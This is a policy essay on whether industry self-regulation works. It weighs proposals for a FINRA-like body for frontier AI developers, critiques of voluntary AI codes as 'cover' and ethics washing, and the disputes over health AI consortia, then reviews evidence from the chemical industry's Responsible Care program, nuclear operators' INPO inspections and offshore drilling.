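Several proposals for AI try to keep the industry's expertise while preventing companies from opting out of the rules. They are based on the self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces an industry's rules, usually under a government agency's supervision. FINRA is the usual model because, as the Cato Institute notes, it and its predecessors could inspect, investigate and expel brokerages under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

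*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out the most detailed version of this view. Every company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to belong to the proposed body, so none could avoid its rules by resigning. The body's examiners would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before use, even if only the developer's own staff would use them.

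A developer that disputed a finding would first go through a process to fix the problem. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the government supervisor would handle major violations by imposing large fines or suspending a model. Developers could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

Thomas also tries to reduce the members' control over the body that polices them. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, compared with 12 to 10 at FINRA. A charge on the companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so it wouldn't depend on any one developer's dues. If the body failed to write a rule by a deadline, the supervisor could write it. Safety officers might need a license from the body to sign off on tests, which would give them a professional standing they would keep if they changed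 employers.

Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each wants its rivals examined. That is plausible when a rule costs a rival more than it costs the firm that complains, but less so when the rule is expensive for all the large developers, since they would then share an interest in weak enforcement. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals so far, and would let the supervisor punish the body for neglecting it.

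Such an organization would no longer be voluntary, and Congress would have to create it. Thomas wants the statute to include an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until then, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would protect participants from antitrust liability, and federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that follow the approved standards. *Governing AI Without Agencies* (Gavoor, 2026) also proposes government purchasing as a backstop. Gavoor describes arrangements ranging from simple codes to bodies that audit their members and penalize them through membership, certification and access to markets. He regards antitrust law as the main limit on these private arrangements.

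A more powerful private body needs stronger checks on its own conduct. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected to FINRA's power to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected a broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best*. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, is more skeptical. Based on the experience of finance, he would give such organizations a narrow role and leave the main responsibility with public regulators.

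The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning lacks most of these features, and its membership is unsettled. Li Jia, writing in Chinese for Wallstreetcn (2026), reports that the first round of evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Those companies could avoid paying for the authority's tests and still benefit from any public trust it earned.

Congress may yet back voluntary rules with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, put forward by members of Congress by December 4, 2026, that would let the government block dangerous models. Two would rely on independent organizations to verify safety. None has become law, but a White House group called the SI Force has given the leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

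## The view that voluntary codes protect the industry from regulation

Some critics hope to repair voluntary rules by adding outside penalties, while others think the rules already do what the industry wants, which is to provide cover. Watchorn and Frederiksen, in *Digital Fairness, AI Self-Regulation and the Limits of Voluntary Safety Framework*, call it an axiom of public policy that corporate self-regulation is ineffective when vast sums of money are at stake. Their examples include tobacco, gambling and finance. But "cover" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

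### Four meanings of "cover"

A code can make good and bad firms look alike, but only if outsiders can't see what members do and joining requires little. The same conditions encourage adverse selection. If a code has this effect, hospitals and insurers will treat all members the same despite their different records, and will change their choices once someone publishes each member's results. AI developers' promises are especially hard to judge from outside. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI systems in use and rates self-regulation the weakest, because a provider's statement about its own system means little unless someone independent verifies it.

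A code can persuade legislators that no law is needed. It prevents a law only if legislators were ready to pass one and believe the code will achieve enough of what the law would. If codes have this effect, one would expect lobbyists to cite them at hearings and bills to stall after a code is announced. Bills stall for many reasons, so stricter laws in similar industries without a code would be stronger evidence.

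Incumbents can also use a code to burden their rivals, but only if they have a say in the drafting and compliance has a fixed cost, which weighs more on small firms. A $500,000 audit equals 0.05% of annual revenue for a vendor with sales of $1 billion, but 25% for one with sales of $2 million. The code also has to be hard to avoid, because a startup can ignore rules that no customer asks about. Incumbents with this aim would therefore press hospitals, insurers or the government to require compliance, and fewer new firms would enter the market. Firms trying to forestall a law, by contrast, want the rules to stay voluntary.

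Replacing the code with a law would not necessarily help the rivals. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who thought that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it relies on technical standards and codes of practice to turn broad requirements into specific duties, and companies have a substantial role in shaping both, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

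Finally, a code can help a firm defend itself after an accident if a court accepts the code as evidence of reasonable care, the firm can document compliance, and the code requires less than the court would otherwise have expected. Vague wording helps the defendant. The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to tell patients about AI that directly affects their care "when appropriate", and Palmieri and colleagues observe that words like "appropriate" leave the hard questions unanswered. A hospital that told no patients could argue that telling them wasn't appropriate. If codes protect firms this way, defendants that adopted one should win more often, or settle for less, than similar defendants that didn't.

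Some proposals would openly offer legal protection in exchange for oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers who volunteer, and that those developers receive some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The paper concedes that these bodies would probably need experts from the AI industry, who may have a financial stake in the companies they certify. It suggests requiring staff to sell such investments and limiting the share of staff who come from the industry.

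### How a modest code can forestall a stricter law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models when firms would volunteer to cut pollution to avoid a law. In their model, firms first decide how much to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organize and lobby for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides try to influence how strict the law will be. Firms can prevent this by voluntarily cutting just enough pollution that consumers no longer find lobbying worthwhile.

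Suppose a law requiring vendors to test readmission scores would be worth $10 million to the public over ten years. Campaigning for the law and drafting it would cost the public $4 million, leaving a net gain of $6 million. Complying would cost the vendors $8 million.

The vendors instead offer a code worth 7 to the public, which costs them 5. A law would now add only 3, less than the 4 it costs to pass, so the campaign ends. The public gains 7 instead of 6 because it avoids the cost of legislating, and the vendors save 3. Both sides are better off, even though the vendors acted only to avoid the law and the public got less testing.

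The vendors had to offer a code worth at least 6, since any weaker code would have left the law worth passing. That minimum depends on how easily the public can legislate. If passing a law cost 8 instead of 4, a code worth 2 would be enough to stop it, and if it cost more than 10, the vendors would have no reason to offer anything. A credible threat of law therefore produces a better code. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in American data. Toxic releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, though those states may have differed in other ways too.

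The public loses when it overestimates the code or the vendors abandon it.

| What happens | Value of the testing | Cost of legislating | Public's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public passes the law | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| The code works as promised | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| The public thinks the code is worth 7, but few vendors follow it | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Vendors drop the code after two of the ten years, and no law follows | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

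In the last two cases the public would have been better off with a law, but at the start it had no way to tell those codes from the successful one. Regular outside checks would reveal the difference while a law was still possible. A code can also do harm by making a later law weaker or harder to pass.

### Ethics washing in AI

Critics call the use of ethical principles in place of AI regulation "ethics washing". In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) credited the term to a talk by Chris Marsden earlier that year. Wagner thought that policymakers who were unable or unwilling to regulate had turned to ethics as the easy option, so that "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation.'" He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted. DeepMind was then at the center of a scandal over the sharing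 of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, which she blamed on the British government.

Wagner, who did not object to ethics as such, proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously. An organization should involve the people affected from early on, allow independent oversight and explain how it reaches decisions. It should keep to a stable list of standards and justify its choice of them. Its ethical commitments must not replace legal rights, and it should say what happens when they conflict with the law. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) likewise warned against letting soft law distract from needed legislation.

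A stronger accusation came from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 members of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines. He wanted the guidelines to include "red lines", meaning uses of AI that they would rule out. He told the European Parliament in March 2019 that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" and that no non-negotiable red lines remained (Metzinger, 2019, *AI at the service of society*). Klöver and Fanta also reported in *No red lines* that industry representatives had succeeded in deleting them. After the guidelines were published in April, Metzinger argued in *Ethics washing made in Europe* that companies cultivate ethical debates to buy time and delay regulation. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) expresses the same disappointment. Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages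 that the final text left out.

The deletions are good evidence that companies influenced the guidelines, but weaker evidence that the guidelines delayed regulation. The EU adopted its binding AI Act in 2024, and nobody can know whether it would have done so sooner without the guidelines.

Companies' language has been easier to study than their motives. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found that only 16 used "ethics" or a related word. The article that used it most was about a new compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. The researchers counted 687 uses of "safe" and its variants in 2024 alone. This fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI relied on the word "ethics" to look responsible. It may have used "safety" for that purpose, or it may have done more work on safety, and word counts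 can't distinguish between the two.

The charge of ethics washing can also be unfair to moral philosophy. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti argues that moral philosophy doesn't require self-regulation and can be used to question it. A philosopher may conclude that a company's ethics board is inadequate and that the public needs a law.

### The charge that health AI consortia favor incumbents

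Startups and their investors objected when CHAI announced in March 2024 that it would help set up private laboratories to review AI products, Reader (2024) reported in Politico. Julie Yoo of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that several of the institutions due to do the reviewing also had programs to develop their own products. A startup might therefore have to submit its tool to a competitor. Punit Soni, head of Suki AI, which makes software to reduce doctors' paperwork, warned that working only with the largest technology companies increased the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate its own regulation. House Republicans later objected to fee-charging laboratories made up of "companies that compete", according to Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*.

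The Trump administration went further in October 2025. Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that established technology companies and large hospital systems had built CHAI, "perhaps looking to undercut their new competitors", and that the Biden administration had given it the power to stifle startups. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. warned of a "regulatory cartel", as Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* reported.

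CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, answered the early critics by inviting them to join. He told Reader that small rural health systems could host laboratories too, and the chair of CHAI's board promised dues on a sliding scale. After the officials' attack, Anderson said that CHAI had nothing to do with government regulation. According to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*, he added that 700 of its 3,000 members were startups and that no company had more than one seat in a working group. But Gizmodo also noted that the founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reports to the directors, which gives them more influence than a startup with one seat in a working group.

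CHAI dropped the planned network early in President Trump's second term, so nobody can check whether it would have rejected startups' tools unfairly. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, Anderson calls the idea a misstep and says hospitals turned out to want help monitoring the AI tools they already used. One well-resourced hospital system was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of them. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the officials' article, but Anderson said no hospitals or other care providers did. The critics had interests of their own, since Soni sells AI tools and Yoo's firm invests in companies that sell them.

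Small hospitals, which often can't afford to test tools themselves, might have benefited from the laboratories. Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of health care organizations should each do all the checking when much of it could be done once. The Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) reports that Cohen and his colleagues want changes to the hospital guidance to ease the burden, particularly on small hospital systems.

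The Joint Commission tried to make its certificate manageable for small hospitals. In Healthcare Dive's *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (2026), William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital officer, says it considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI committee but dropped the idea because a small hospital's chief operating officer may also fix the boiler. The Joint Commission also asked organizations how much work the requirements would take, and changed some in response. As a result of this flexibility, hospitals with very different levels of scrutiny can earn the same certificate.

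### How a promise made for show can change conduct

Defenders of voluntary codes reply that a public promise can bind a company whatever its motives. If a vendor has promised to test its readmission score on patients over 80, a critic can ask for the results and publicize a refusal. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies against their commitments. A hospital can copy the vendor's promise into the purchase contract and sue if the vendor breaks it. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company whose promise deceives consumers about its practices.

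Employees can also use a company's stated values against it. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on responsible AI, and staff protested that one member's views were incompatible with the council's purpose. Google dissolved the council within two weeks, which showed the staff's influence but left the company without that outside body.

Promises are less useful to critics when they are vague or easy to withdraw. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that AI developers revise their commitments unilaterally. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) adds that such promises depend on political continuity. The Biden administration got AI companies to pledge to mark AI-generated content, but the next administration's focus on competitiveness left the future of watermarking uncertain.

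A code adopted for show can also change practice. Suppose a hospital writes an AI policy only to impress its accreditor and appoints a nurse to run it. She lists the hospital's AI tools, notices that nobody has tested the readmission score, and asks why. The sociologist Tim Hallett described a similar change at an American elementary school in a 2010 study, *The Myth Incarnate*. Teachers had worked with little supervision under accountability rules that existed mostly on paper, until a new principal began to enforce them. This caused turmoil, which suggests that someone with authority has to want the change and withstand the resistance.

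*AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) describes the ethics programs of "the most committed firms" in AI as substantive, though this could be a selection effect. Oversight can weaken after a company sets it up. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) found that ethics reviews continued at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, but competition reduced their authority over what the companies released. He relied on public documents and chose only companies under intense competition, so he couldn't compare them with similar companies under less pressure. If he is right, a company can adopt a code sincerely and still end up using it as cover.

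## Chemical and nuclear companies: whether joining a program changes conduct

The American chemical and nuclear industries each set up a safety program after a disaster, and both programs have run for decades. Chemical plants report their toxic releases and serious accidents to the government whether or not they belong to the industry's program, so researchers can compare members with non-members. They can't do the same for the nuclear industry, because every plant operator joined.

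### What Responsible Care asked of its members

Americans were losing confidence in chemical companies in the 1980s, the decade of the Bhopal accident. King and Lenox cite polls in which favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose original purpose was to protect its members from harmful regulation, responded with Responsible Care. According to Lenox, the association's stated reasons included avoiding costly government intervention.

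Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, employee health, transport, customers' use of the products, and relations with neighbors. They required companies to perform certain functions and employ certain specialists but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying how large. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices.

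Each company assessed its own progress annually, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. No outsider had to verify it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote in 2000. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist."

Members had also promised to make their safety and environmental policies public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organization, tested this promise in 1992 by phoning 192 member facilities with nine questions. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. In 1996 the association began sending teams from other companies to review each member's management process. When the advocacy group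 repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share what the program required.

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which US plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. Their sample contained 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but most members were large, and together they owned about a third of the plants.

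The researchers weighted the releases by toxicity, since a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. They took the weights from the rules on accidental spills, which require emergency action after a spill of one pound of the most toxic chemicals but 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless one such as isopropyl alcohol. A pound of the most toxic chemicals therefore counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. The researchers then compared each plant's weighted releases with the amount they would expect given its size and branch of the industry.

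Large firms, firms with well-known names and firms that mainly made chemicals were more likely to join the program, as the theory of shared reputation predicts. But so were firms that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry. This looks like adverse selection, although King and Lenox note that members may simply have reported their releases more carefully than other firms.

The whole industry's weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, but on average members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain it, when the researchers used fixed effects, which compares each firm with itself over time. This method removes lasting differences between firms, such as old equipment, but it can detect an effect of membership only from firms that join or leave during the study, and few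 did.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the program began. From 1990 on, non-members' yearly rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher than before, while members' was less than two points higher. This gap remained statistically significant with fixed effects. Responsible Care may have improved non-members more than members, perhaps because activists and neighbors turned their attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the program achieved.

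Selection effects remained a problem for this research, since dirty firms might join because they find it hard to cut pollution. If the association had drawn its members by lottery, researchers could have compared winners with losers. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for a substitute for a lottery, which economists call an instrumental variable. It had to make some firms more likely to join without directly changing how much a particular plant polluted.

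Dow Chemical, for example, might own one plant in New Jersey and another in Louisiana. If New Jersey officials press Dow to clean up its plant there, joining Responsible Care requires less extra work, so Dow becomes more likely to join. If Dow joins, the Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Researchers can compare many plants in this position with similar plants whose owners faced no such pressure elsewhere. If the first group ends up cleaner, membership is the likely cause.

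The reasoning fails if Dow develops a cleaner process for New Jersey and then installs it in Louisiana. Pressure in New Jersey would then reduce pollution in Louisiana even if Responsible Care had no effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assumed that this rarely happened. Their statistical tests did not reject the assumption, but no test can prove that an instrument is valid.

Their final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants owned by Responsible Care members released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so membership offset roughly four years of that decline. The size of the increase is uncertain because an earlier draft with a smaller sample found no significant difference on average, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution.

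Joining could increase pollution if members face less pressure from activists and neighbors and so put less effort into cutting their releases. In the draft, membership had its worst effect on plants that had previously been cleaner. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that pressure or advice from other members may have restrained the dirtiest plants.

### Whether members had fewer accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, which studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital. Members had a higher raw accident rate, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12 for non-members, but they also tended to have larger and more polluting plants.

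To deal with selection, the researchers used another instrumental variable, the share of a company's toxic releases made up of certain hazardous air pollutants. Federal law requires companies to install strict controls on these pollutants. A company with a high share has to cut them anyway, so it can follow Responsible Care's pollution code at little extra cost and get good publicity for joining. The share should therefore affect whether a company joins but not, by itself, how many accidents it has, because equipment that captures these pollutants does not stop a worker from falling or a tank from bursting. The researchers also adjusted for other influences on safety, including plant size, unions and past government inspections.

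They then estimated how many accidents the member plants would have had with and without the program.

| Accidents a year per 100 member plants | Without the program | With the program | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Only those involving leaks, fires, explosions, high pressure or violations of safety rules related to the program's codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |

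The 69.3% reduction in the first row would mean that Responsible Care prevented more than two serious accidents for every one that happened. There are several reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. The result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The estimate of 4.31 accidents without the program is almost four times the actual rate among non-members, so member plants would have had to be far more dangerous to begin with. The two rows also contradict each other, because the accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, and a total of 4.31 cannot include 6.70 of them. Because the estimates are so imprecise, they are better evidence that accidents fell than of the size of the reduction.

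The researchers also tried matching, which pairs each member plant with the non-member plant that most resembles it. For example, they might compare two plants with 200 workers each, similar products and similar inspections, only one of which belongs to Responsible Care. By this method, membership prevented 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. Members actually had 1.59, so they would have had about 2.25 without membership, and the reduction is a little under 30%.

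Matching accounts only for differences that researchers have recorded. If members used hotter or more volatile processes than the plants they were paired with, matching would understate the benefit of joining. An instrumental variable can correct for such unrecorded differences, but only if it is related to accidents solely through its effect on membership. The true effect may lie between the two estimates, but it could also lie outside them.

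Even by the smaller estimate, the program prevented about seven serious accidents a year at its 1,037 member plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran value this at $180 million a year, based on average property damage of $26 million per accident. That figure may be too high, since an accident can put three people in the hospital and do little damage to the plant.

The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the program helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. Non-members had a legal reason to catch up, because in 1992 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, introduced a standard for preventing chemical accidents that also applied to them.

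### Why a program might prevent accidents but not pollution

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by the costs and benefits of each improvement to the company. A company that prevents an explosion avoids lawsuits and may pay less for insurance. It can often prevent one without much new equipment if senior managers focus on safety and correct the errors they find. Responsible Care encouraged this focus by having chief executives sign the yearly reports and question one another at regional meetings. Workers had good reason to cooperate because they were the most likely to be hurt.

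To cut toxic releases, a company usually has to redesign a process or buy expensive treatment equipment. Several of the chemicals in the register were unregulated, so a company that spent money to reduce them might get nothing in return. People who lived downwind bore most of the harm. They might fall ill only years later, and could seldom trace an illness to a particular plant.

Outsiders can also notice an accident more easily than unusually high toxic releases. A fire draws reporters, and everyone knows whose plant it is. Toxic releases were public too, but to learn whether the local plant was unusually dirty, a neighbor would have had to weight its chemicals by toxicity and compare it with plants of the same size and type, which King and Lenox needed a statistical model to do.

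This explanation came after the results and rests on a single program, so it needs testing elsewhere.

### What outside certification added

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that laws and regulations covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require every member to get a certificate from an independent auditor. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to pass their first audit. They must renew the certificate every three years.

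Auditors visit a company's headquarters and plants to check that it has a management system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting problems. The certificate sets no limit on emissions, so an auditor may approve a good system at a plant that still emits more than its competitors.

The new requirement let researchers compare how members and non-members changed after 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect.

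How much such a result proves depends on how small an effect the study could have detected. Suppose 400 certified plants would normally have 1.3 serious accidents per 100 plants each year, or about 31 in six years. If certification prevented a fifth of them, there would be 25. But the total could easily vary by five or six through luck, so a study of this size might miss a real benefit. Emissions data are more informative because every plant in the register reports a figure every year, although new equipment can make one plant's figure drop suddenly.

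In their early draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no significant effect of membership on pollution. The plausible effects ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The result is still useful because it makes a large benefit unlikely, though it doesn't show that membership did harm.

The certification studies measure only what compulsory audits added to a program that was already more than 15 years old, at companies subject to the same laws as their competitors. The association approved the requirement in 2002, so some members may have improved before 2005, which would make the effect of certification look smaller than it was.

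Certification may work better outside Responsible Care. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado review research on ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also uses outside auditors. In two of the most careful studies, by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel, certified plants reduced their emissions more than others did. A third study found no link between certification and lower emissions. Plants choose whether to seek ISO 14001, while every member of Responsible Care had to be certified, so the better results may partly reflect which plants volunteered. Responsible Care's record still suggests that hiring auditors does not make a weak program effective if they examine how a plant is managed and not what it releases.

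### How nuclear operators inspect one another

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is a study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the nuclear industry set up in December 1979. INPO sends inspectors, whereas Responsible Care relied on self-assessment.

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes the inspections, which take place about every two years. A team of 15 to 20 people, including experienced staff from other companies, visits the plant. They watch employees at work, test how control room crews handle simulated problems, and examine whether managers put safety first. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments. The people on loan bring current experience to the teams and take good ideas back to their own plants.

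INPO then grades each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin). Chief executives learn one another's grades at a yearly meeting. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reproduces an executive's account of the meeting. INPO's president showed the companies' names and grades on a screen, starting with the best, and the executive said that seeing the rankings "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs." By the time the president got to the fours and fives, the meeting had turned to a frank discussion of those companies' problems.

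INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. This made executives nervous, and inspectors began to write in cautious, diplomatic language. INPO now gives each report only to the plant's owner, and its chief executive said in 2010 that discussions had become more open as a result. But because the reports are confidential, the public cannot judge whether the inspectors are strict enough.

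Nuclear plant operators have financial reasons to take inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) seriously. The industry's mutual insurance company can read the reports and look for problems that might make a plant uninsurable. INPO can also suspend a member that refuses to correct serious faults, which would limit that member's ability to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to do so. A chemical company that left Responsible Care faced no comparable loss.

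The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet," can shut a plant down. INPO keeps its dealings with each member private, but if it learns of a defect that federal rules require someone to report, it must make sure the NRC is told. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

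### How much INPO improved safety

Nuclear plants improved greatly after INPO began work. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, but by 2007 most had none. Workers' collective radiation dose and their rate of industrial accidents both fell by a factor of seven. Plants' electricity output rose from 63% of capacity in the early 1980s to over 91% in 2007.

Taylor and Wolak call INPO a major factor in the improvement, but they do not measure its separate effect. Universal membership solved the problem of free riding, but it also means that researchers cannot compare members with nonmembers the way they can in the chemical industry.

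Several other things changed in the same years. The NRC tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island. Companies merged or hired more experienced firms to run their plants, and the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012. New technology also helped. Leaking steam generator tubes had caused many of the problems of the early 1980s, and INPO's report attributes part of the later progress to companies replacing their generators. The industry's research institute also developed better ways to find worn parts.

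Owners had also gained a financial reason to avoid breakdowns. In 1988, for example, California fixed the price of electricity from the Diablo Canyon plant well above the plant's running costs, so its owner earned more by keeping it running. This makes output a poor measure of safety. A well-maintained plant runs for more of the year, but so does one whose owner puts off a necessary shutdown. Taylor and Wolak worry that owners will be tempted to delay shutdowns where market prices can rise sharply. In Texas, prices reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, while a nuclear plant's running costs were about $15.

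The timing of the improvement is some evidence that INPO helped. Unplanned shdowns had been getting rarer at each plant as its staff gained experience, but the decline sped up after Three Mile Island and was largest at the plants with the worst records. Executives at those plants would have been the most embarrassed in front of their peers, but a stricter regulator would also have watched those plants most closely, so we cannot separate INPO's effect from the regulator's based on timing.

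At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's inspectors found that managers were not enforcing high standards, and a year later they found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and met with him, but another inspection still found many faults. INPO then brought in an industry panel, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. The new managers made the changes INPO wanted. But before the old managers left, the NRC had ordered the plant to shut down, in March 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO had correctly identified the problems but could not get them fixed while the plant was still running.

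Peers and regulators can also miss the same danger. In 2002, workers making repairs at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about six inches deep in the lid of the reactor vessel. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that only three-eighths of an inch of stainless steel held back the radioactive coolant. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had allowed the plant to keep running despite strong signs that it was violating the rules, and INPO's regular inspections had not prevented the damage. INPO afterwards sent recommendations to every American plant, and its inspectors checked what each had done about them.

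Even nuclear plants applied some voluntary rules unevenly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had let operators decide how to implement guidelines for managing severe accidents. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, an NRC task force found that plants had implemented them inconsistently, and it recommended a binding rule.

### The attempt to copy INPO in offshore drilling

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the worst offshore oil spill in US history. A few weeks earlier, the rig's owner, Transocean, had surveyed its crews. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, about 46% of those surveyed thought some coworkers were afraid to report unsafe situations. Inspectors from other companies might have learned this by interviewing the crews.

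President Obama's commission on the spill considered asking the oil industry to create a body like INPO. One of its chairmen said that such a body would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported in August 2010. Michael Morris, the head of a power company that belonged to INPO, argued that a similar organization would have spread the lessons about drilling practices long before the accident. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead identify Responsible Care as the model for the commission's proposal. The choice of model matters because a copy of the original Responsible Care would have left drilling companies to assess themselves.

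In 2011 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, set up the Center for Offshore Safety, whose members have outside auditors check their safety management systems. These audits are closer to the certification that Responsible Care introduced in 2005 than to INPO's graded inspections by peers. The institute also lobbies for the industry, whereas INPO does not promote nuclear power because it believes doing so would damage its objectivity. Since 2011 federal rules have also required offshore operators to have a safety management system.

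Drilling companies have weaker reasons than nuclear operators to police one another. Taylor and Wolak point out that a single nuclear accident could close the whole industry, because utilities can generate electricity in other ways. Oil is harder to replace, and offshore drilling continued after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Regulators also set the prices that many nuclear operators could charge, which limited what they could gain by taking risks. Drilling companies compete for profitable sites, so they have more to lose by sharing what they know, and AI developers are in a similar position. Responsibility for a well is also divided among companies. BP was in charge of the Deepwater Horizon well, but Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton supplied the cement, so a safety grade for any one company would have covered only part of the danger.

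## Medicine: monitoring standards in anesthesia and registration of clinical trials

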